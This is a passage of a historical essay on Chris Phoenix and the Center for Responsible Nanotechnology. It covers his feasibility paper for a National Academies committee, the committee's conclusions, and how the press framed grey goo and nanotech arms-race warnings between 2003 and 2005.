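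To show why the second milestone mattered, Phoenix estimated how long a tool takes to make its own weight in product. A scanning probe microscope might weigh two kilograms and place ten carbon atoms a second. One carbon atom weighs about 2 × 10^-26 kilograms, so the microscope would have to place 10^26 of them. That would take 10^25 seconds, or roughly 300 million billion years. (The paper has 10^26 seconds, which is a slip.)

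A tool one-tenth as long weighs a thousandth as much and can move about ten times as often, so it makes its own weight 10,000 times sooner. The time falls with the fourth power of the length. Shrinking the tool from ten centimetres to 100 nanometres, a factor of a million, therefore cuts the time by a factor of 10^24, to about ten seconds. Phoenix got 100 seconds because of his earlier slip, but his conclusion still holds, because he thought that even 10,000 seconds, about the time an inkjet printer takes to print its own weight in ink, would be good enough.

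The calculation cannot show that the small tool would work. The tool would have to perform ten million operations a second, which Phoenix put at about ten times the rate of the fastest known enzymes, and place nearly every atom correctly.

The paper allows for a wider range of methods than his 2001 forecast of a diamond-like assembler. One route would use polymers, chains of small molecules that fold into working shapes, as proteins do. A machine that only controls whether the next link is added does not need to be very stiff, and he thought a polymer system able to build copies of itself was "a fairly small step" from what chemists could already do. Another route would build solid shapes in liquid from larger molecular blocks. The machine would only need to be accurate enough to bring each block to the right building site, because the chemistry would pull it into its exact position. The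 most ambitious route was mechanical assembly in a vacuum, though he acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out and checked a complete set of reactions for it. He described these methods as a continuum starting from established techniques, although two months earlier he had drawn a much sharper line between self-assembly and molecular manufacturing.

Large products raise another problem because they contain so many tiny parts that some will certainly be defective. Phoenix proposed including spares. If a job needs eight devices, the builder installs nine, and the group fails only if at least two of them do. If each device has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the group fails about 0.34% of the time. If a product needs eight such groups and the builder adds a ninth as a spare, the set of groups fails about 0.04% of the time. Each level of spares adds only an eighth to the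 mass.

The scheme works only if single devices are already fairly reliable. Phoenix pointed out that above a failure rate of about 3%, a group of nine is no better than a single device. The scheme also doesn't protect against shared faults, such as a design error or an air leak that affects all nine devices, because the spare fails with the rest.

He ended by recommending studies of friction, tiny motors, ways of gripping molecules, fault tolerance and how small a machine can be before heat vibrations make it useless. He concluded that molecular manufacturing "may have been underappreciated" and might deserve more attention. In the published paper, he wrote that some government or large corporation might launch an all-out project, and that nobody could judge how likely this was without better estimates of the work involved. The paper gives no date for the technology's arrival and doesn't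 mention weapons, terrorism or grey goo.

In the same month as the workshop, CRN gave Rawstern a forecast date and a warning about geopolitics. It was reasonable to leave these out of the paper for the committee, because the committee had to decide whether the technology was feasible, and warnings about nanotech wars would not have impressed anyone who thought nanofactories were impossible. But without them, the officials in the room got little idea from the paper of why CRN considered the research urgent.

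### What the committee concluded

The committee went further than the wording of the act required. It quickly found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices. Then, according to the National Research Council chapter, it chose to consider molecular manufacturing as well, asking whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision.

Part of the analysis supported Phoenix. Simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a faulty product grows with the number of parts. If one join in 10,000 goes wrong, a structure with 1,000 joins comes out perfect about 90% of the time, but one with 100,000 joins does so only about once in 22,000 attempts. The committee concluded that very complex products would generally need something more than self-assembly. But it could not find a "bright line" between self-assembly and these other methods, because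 as a process becomes more complicated, more of the information comes from the system controlling it and less from the molecules.

The committee was much more cautious than Phoenix about molecular manufacturing and declined to predict how well such systems could eventually perform. To make large objects, the machines would need very low error rates, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. The committee accepted that the technical arguments used established science, but pointed out that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. It thought the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan.

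The National Research Council chapter places the work in a tradition of "visionary engineering analysis", along with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets and current studies of space elevators. The comparison is partly favorable, since Tsiolkovsky was right, but the first satellite was launched 54 years after his paper and no space elevator has been built.

The committee was more willing to extrapolate for chipmaking. If the smallest features manufacturers could produce kept halving about every five years, industry would reach atomic dimensions in about forty years, around 2046. This estimate is for carving patterns into a surface rather than building up a product, so it is not a forecast for nanofactories. Still, it is decades later than CRN's dates for a far more capable technology.

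Phoenix and the committee both wanted more research, but of different kinds. Many of the studies Phoenix proposed aimed to better estimate what the technology could do and what it would cost. The committee thought the field already had plenty of theory. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the long-term models. It suggested starting with a few basic steps that would be useful in their own right.

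The committee seems to have been right about this. In 2026 the Ottawa researchers were still working on the step that Phoenix had called almost achieved in 2005. Their counts of successes and failures on real surfaces were what moved the argument forward. The polymer route was not a small step either, since Phoenix was still proposing in 2014 that makers begin with folded DNA.

Phoenix's influence on the result is hard to find. The chapter's notes cite Drexler's work repeatedly but never cite Phoenix's. He may have helped the committee distinguish self-assembly from programmable manufacturing, which was the purpose of his session, but several other speakers could have done the same.

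### Tucson, the roadmap and Foresight

CRN held its first conference, *Challenges & Opportunities: The Future of Nano & Bio Technologies*, in Tucson, Arizona, on 10–12 September 2007. *CRNano Conference Presentations* (2007), a list published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the title of Phoenix's talk as "A history of nanotechnology — From 1959 to 2029". The first date probably refers to the physicist Richard Feynman's well-known 1959 lecture on manipulating matter at small scales. The list does not include a summary of the talk, so it is unclear from this source what Phoenix expected to happen by 2029.

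At CRN's own meeting, Treder spoke on "Circles of concern", and others covered economics, energy, planetary engineering, environmental law and turning coastal deserts green. Von Ehr of Zyvex also spoke, according to Nanowerk's *CRN nanotechnology conference presentations online* (2007), which announced that most of the slides were available to download.

Phoenix wrote live reports on other people's ideas at the October 2007 launch of the *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems*, which Foresight had drawn up with the research organisation Battelle. He was a Senior Associate of Foresight, but that does not mean he gave talks at its events.

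### Global catastrophic risks

The Future of Humanity Institute listed Phoenix as a speaker at its Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, held in Oxford in July 2008. His biography for the event highlighted his nanofactory paper and an outline called *Thirty Essential Nanotechnology Studies*, the research agenda that CRN had been asking others to take up.

Phoenix and Treder also wrote the chapter on nanotechnology for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The chapter has separate sections on global war, economic and social disruption, destructive global governance, radical enhancement of intelligence, environmental degradation and "ecophagy", the consumption of the biosphere by grey goo. Hardly any of this appears in the paper for the National Academies, because the committee had asked about feasibility.

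The section on governance also differs from Phoenix's article of August 2003, in which he presented international administration as the likely way to control molecular manufacturing. Five years later, he and Treder counted bad global government among the catastrophes the technology might cause.

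## How the press framed CRN's warnings and how Phoenix answered

In 2003, newspaper readers who knew of any danger from molecular manufacturing probably knew of grey goo. Phoenix had advised people in 2001 not to focus on it, and CRN worried far more about war. Between 2003 and 2005, he and Treder repeatedly tried to shift public attention from runaway machines to deliberate misuse, with mixed results.

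### How grey goo came to dominate the coverage

Drexler described the scenario in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Building anything large out of single molecules would take enormous numbers of tiny machines, and living things offered a model for making them. *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004), a bulletin from the campaign organisation ETC Group, explains that a cell contains all the information and equipment it needs to copy itself, and that Drexler imagined a mechanical counterpart. The danger was that such machines might multiply out of control, as cancer cells do.

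In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had included a worst case because he feared people would be so taken with the benefits that they ignored the risks. He had not expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the popular picture of the technology. He wished he had chosen a less catchy name and started describing desktop factories sooner.

The idea of grey goo reached a much larger audience in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote a magazine article about technologies that might threaten humanity. The science writer Philip Ball wrote in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* that grey goo had been "everywhere" since then. Ball was not worried about it himself, but Britain's science minister had admitted that it was central to his own worries about nanotechnology. In 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about swarms of tiny flying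 robots that evolve and attack people.

The Prince of Wales raised concerns about nanotechnology at the end of April 2003. Tabloids put grey goo on their front pages, according to ETC Group's *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003). In *Small cause for concern*, Highfield (2003) wrote in the Spectator that the Prince's great worry sounded like the plot of a science-fiction novel because it was one. The Prince later denied ever using the term "grey goo" or believing that tiny robots would devour the planet, according to Times Higher Education's *Renewed calls for assessment of nanotechnology risks* (2004). About a week before the headlines, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had announced eleven separate risks in *CRN publishes list of future nanotech dangers* (2003), which Phoenix called preliminary findings.

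In early 2004 the BBC science series *Horizon* used similar images. One annoyed viewer, Dr_Barnowl, complained in a post on Foresight's website, *BBC Airs Scaremongering Nanotech Documentary*, that the programme showed computer-generated goo whirling over a desert, intercut with decaying animals and talk of "our day of reckoning". Dr_Barnowl conceded that the programme mentioned some benefits and that its web pages were moderate. According to the post, the programme also covered spying devices and weapons aimed at particular genetic groups. Dr_Barnowl treated these as extra scaremongering, although CRN wanted people to discuss just this kind of deliberate misuse.

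Even journalists who dismissed grey goo focused on it. In May 2004 The Scotsman included *Prey* in a list of fictional catastrophes and quoted a physicist who thought people had exaggerated nanotechnology's dangers "to the point of being ridiculous". (The journalist Howard Lovy reproduced the item on his blog in *Thanks for the Nanomemories, Part II* (2004).) A reader could come away frightened or reassured without learning that anyone was worried about an arms race.

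Part of the reason is probably that grey goo needs little explanation, since anyone can picture a swarm eating a forest. To worry about a nanofactory arms race, a reader has to understand what a nanofactory is, believe that one could work, and think through how rival governments would react.

### The argument of "Safe Exponential Manufacturing"

Phoenix and Drexler published their answer, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", on 9 June 2004 as an opinion piece in the Institute of Physics journal *Nanotechnology*. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) reprints the abstract. The abstract begins by explaining that people had linked the technology to grey goo because exponential manufacturing might also happen when nobody wanted it.

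A grey goo machine would have to do more than copy itself. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) had listed the other requirements six months earlier in *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003), a same-day reply to the New York Times Magazine article "The Gray Goo Problem". The machine would have to survive in the open, move about, and turn whatever it found into power and raw materials. It would also need a fairly large computer to store and process its own complete blueprint. A machine that lacked any one of these abilities could not become grey goo, and CRN said a manufacturing system would need none of them.

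Phoenix and Drexler proposed simple robot arms fixed inside a desktop-sized factory. Treder (2004), in *Grey Goo in Perspective*, CRN's press release for the paper, compared an arm removed from the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. The factory would be no more mobile than a desktop printer, and someone would have to supply it with purified raw materials. It could not use materials from its natural surroundings, because natural chemicals are too varied. The University of Toronto Magazine illustrated this with the difference between a dandelion and a lion. The factory also would not need to be capable of gradual mutation, so it would have no way to evolve the missing abilities.

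According to the Institute of Physics release, which Phys.org ran as *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), an accident during development would be just as unlikely because the early machines would be tools that could not operate by themselves.

Phoenix and Drexler accepted that physics would still allow somebody to build a runaway replicator on purpose, and wrote that the world could and should prohibit such machines. But they thought building one would be very difficult and few people would have a reason to try. Weapons that do not copy themselves would be easier to build and more likely to attract funding. Phoenix said in CRN's release that a convenient, large-scale manufacturing capacity could produce such weapons "in unprecedented quantity", which could lead to an unstable arms race and a devastating war. He wanted policy studies to treat this danger as a primary concern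 and runaway replication as a more distant one.

The case against an accident is persuasive, provided that people build factories of this kind. But the claim that self-replication is unnecessary is easy to misread. CRN expected a nanofactory to build a duplicate on command in about an hour, yet ETC Group told its readers that the new nanofactories would have no self-replicating capability. Phoenix and Drexler had ruled out only the need for a machine that copies itself without orders or supplies. Exponential growth was still possible, and it was the reason they feared an arms race.

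The argument also applies only to non-biological machines. Douglas Parr of Greenpeace, whom Rawstern quoted in February 2005, thought that combining nanotechnology with biotechnology could produce self-replicating "machines" much sooner than the usual grey goo scenario, and with fewer conceptual leaps. Living cells already feed, reproduce and mutate, so showing that a machine bolted to a desk is safe doesn't address his concern.

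### What the June 2004 reports kept

Three organisations issued press releases about the paper, with different emphases. The Institute of Physics announced in its headline that a nanotechnology pioneer had slain the grey goo "myths". Its opening paragraphs, as published in SpaceDaily's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays 'Grey Goo' Myths* (2004), are entirely reassuring and name Drexler but not Phoenix. Foresight's release was also mostly reassuring, though it listed national security among the areas the technology would affect, and Christine Peterson mentioned preventing "acts of aggression". Only CRN's release led with the more serious risks.

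The Institute also wrote that Drexler "admits" self-replicating machines are not vital, which made the paper sound like a confession. Drexler had already described factory-like systems in *Nanosystems* in 1992, but retracting his own doomsday scenario makes a better story than two engineers refining a design. The BBC's headline, which Foresight listed, was "Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'". It mentions neither Phoenix nor the weapons, though the rest of the report may have.

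The Sydney Morning Herald reported both parts of the message, but awkwardly. Drexler complained that the newspaper had him saying there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, warned of "a far more serious danger" from powerful non-replicating weapons. He called such summaries incoherent. The first phrase misrepresents the paper. The second closely matches Phoenix's statement in CRN's release, so the warning about weapons had reached at least one general newspaper.

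The BBC and the Herald are the only general news outlets identified here as covering the paper. Their two reports, one known only by its headline, are not enough to show how the press as a whole treated it. Most of the other coverage identified came from specialists. SpaceDaily and Phys.org ran the Institute's release as news, and Lovy posted it on his blog under the title *Gray Goo Who?* (2004). Readers of these sites were more likely than most to know the subject already.

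Two magazines that had more time to digest the paper covered it differently. That summer The New Atlantis, in its *Notes & Briefs* column, explained why nobody needed runaway replicators and named weapons, economic disruption and political abuse as dangers the authors considered more serious. It also pointed out that Drexler had for years been calling grey goo extremely unlikely. That autumn the University of Toronto Magazine reported that scaremongering had diverted attention from "real safety concerns" and that the technology could be "inherently safe", but it did not say what those concerns were or mention war.

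Lack of space does not explain the omission. In August 2003 The Kurzweil Library had summarized Phoenix's article for the Federation of American Scientists in about a hundred words. The summary still lists six risks, with an unstable arms race first and grey goo fourth, and includes his forecast and his call for high-level planning. It is clearly a warning, though it leaves out nearly all his reasoning, so a reader cannot tell why an arms race would be unstable or which risks Phoenix thought most likely.

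Phoenix and Drexler are partly to blame for the one-sided summaries. They put "safe" in the title, and in the abstract they called nanotechnology-based fabrication "inherently safe" several sentences before mentioning weapons. They meant safe from runaway replication. CRN put this better in its release, where it said that fabrication could be completely safe from out-of-control replication and immediately warned of misuse.

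### Public opinion and the nanobots briefing

In February 2005 Rawstern asked CRN whether it could lay the "media-hyped" concerns about grey goo to rest. Phoenix and Treder answered jointly that they probably could not. They then repeated much of the paper's abstract but softened one word, saying people should "avoid" building dangerous replicators where the abstract had said "prohibited".

They also doubted that the public was very worried. They cited a survey that North Carolina State University researchers had released the previous summer, which they described as the first nationally representative survey of American attitudes to nanotechnology. Most respondents viewed nanotechnology positively overall and expected its benefits to outweigh its risks, but most did not trust the industry's business leaders to minimise risks to people. CRN was pleased that the four leading risks included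 economic disruption, arms races and loss of privacy. The other, inhaling nanoparticles, came third, and scenarios like the one in *Prey* ranked lower.

CRN gave no sample size or percentages, so its answer does not show how large these majorities were or how far apart the risks ranked. CRN also did not say whether respondents had thought of the risks themselves or picked them from a list. If they picked from a list, a high ranking for arms races might mean only that the phrase sounded alarming, not that the public had absorbed CRN's argument.

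Even so, the survey was better evidence of public opinion than the headlines. In December 2003, CRN took the New York Times Magazine article, recent fiction and remarks by scientists as signs of "significant public concern". Fourteen months later, CRN suggested that public worry about grey goo might be "more of a manufactured story than a real issue". Scott Mize, Foresight's president, similarly told Rawstern that the media seemed to be the group most concerned about grey goo.

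CRN nevertheless returned to the subject within weeks. *Nanobots Not Needed* (Treder, 2005), a briefing dated 2 March that CRN offered to editors for free publication, urged journalists to correct the idea that molecular manufacturing depends on tiny free-roaming robots. It said that nobody worries about an inkjet printer crawling off the desk to steal ink cartridges. The briefing referred to "the real dangers" but identified them only through a link in a footnote. An editor who printed only the main text would have reassured readers without warning them about weapons, much as the Toronto magazine had done.

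Readers of the newsgroup where Treder posted it were unimpressed. John Novak objected that CRN kept citing "studies" of public confusion without identifying any, and that all its footnotes led back to CRN. He disputed the claim that no credible researchers envisioned self-replicating nanobots, citing a book chapter by Ummat, Dubey, Sharma and Mavroidis that proposed robots able to copy themselves when required. More broadly, he argued that showing replicators are unnecessary does not stop someone from building them.

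Jim Logajan, another reader, gave a reason to build replicators. A nanofactory that runs only on purified chemicals would leave its owner dependent on whoever sells them, just as printer owners depend on ink cartridges. Logajan wanted devices that could use local raw materials because they would free people from that control. This is a good objection to the claim that there is "little incentive" to build replicators. Well-meaning people might try to build a machine that can digest soil, but it would still be very hard to design, so the objection does not make an accident likely.

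### Critics who thought CRN was looking too far ahead

CRN complained that grey goo diverted attention from more important dangers. David Berube, a communication scholar at the University of South Carolina, made the same complaint about molecular manufacturing. In the December 2003 newsletter by Rawstern and Treder, he said that focusing on molecular manufacturing would draw interest away from applied nanoscience. He argued that people tire if everything is a cause for concern, so it matters how far ahead they look. He was worried about nanoparticles in sunscreens and paints.

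Berube agreed with CRN in part. He said in the same interview that goo was nothing to fear, but that weapons enhanced by nanotechnology scared him. They disagreed about which problems deserved attention first, and the facts of the time favoured Berube, because people were already exposed to engineered nanomaterials. ETC Group reported in 2004 that an unofficial Environmental Protection Agency document listed well over 100 products based on nanoscale technologies, either on sale or close to it. It also quoted Vicki Colvin, who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, as saying that one could count the toxicological studies of engineered nanomaterials on one hand.

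It is less clear that CRN diverted anyone's attention from existing materials, such as those in sunscreen. It was a small volunteer group, and the official panels that considered nanotechnology's risks in those years spent most of their time on those materials. If fantasies about nanotechnology did distract people, *Prey* and the tabloids probably contributed much more than Phoenix did.

Josh Wolfe, a venture capitalist at Lux Capital, told Rawstern that discussing scenarios was right but that "prohibitive or preemptive policy today would be premature". He thought that technologies evolve according to market demand and social acceptance, and that nobody can easily predict how people will use them. Treder argued for early policy in the same issue because he expected the last stages of development to go quickly, perhaps ending in a surprise announcement.

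Wolfe had a financial interest in light regulation, but he was right about the timing. Treder suggested that a project begun in 2004 might cost $5 billion and take eight years, but that by 2010 it might need only $500 million and three years. Rules written in 2003 to meet that schedule would have governed machines that still do not exist. Wolfe's faith in markets is less convincing when applied to new weapons, the danger CRN feared most. Customers can refuse a bad appliance and wait for a better one, but people attacked with a new weapon have no such choice.

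Phoenix's closest reply to this kind of criticism is *Time and Nanotech*, a letter to The Scientist, although he was answering an essay by Chris MacDonald rather than Berube or Wolfe. He agreed with almost everything MacDonald had written. He accepted that existing nanoscale technologies needed only the ethical tools that people apply to other technologies, and that nobody should confuse them with molecular manufacturing. But he denied that this was a reason to ignore the longer-term prospect. He wrote that researchers had already built several programmable manufacturing systems at the nanometre scale, and that one not much better than a ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could revolutionise several fields. He added that nobody could rule out a system that made large products or even copies of itself, and that the effects would require planning well in advance.

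This is a more cautious argument than the one CRN usually made. In 2003 Phoenix had "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades. In the letter he called being unsure "an appropriate scientific position" and argued from possibilities nobody could rule out. That argument is enough to justify the studies he kept asking for, which would have been cheap, but it is a much weaker reason for the single worldwide development programme that Treder had called the safest course, which would likely have cost billions of dollars.
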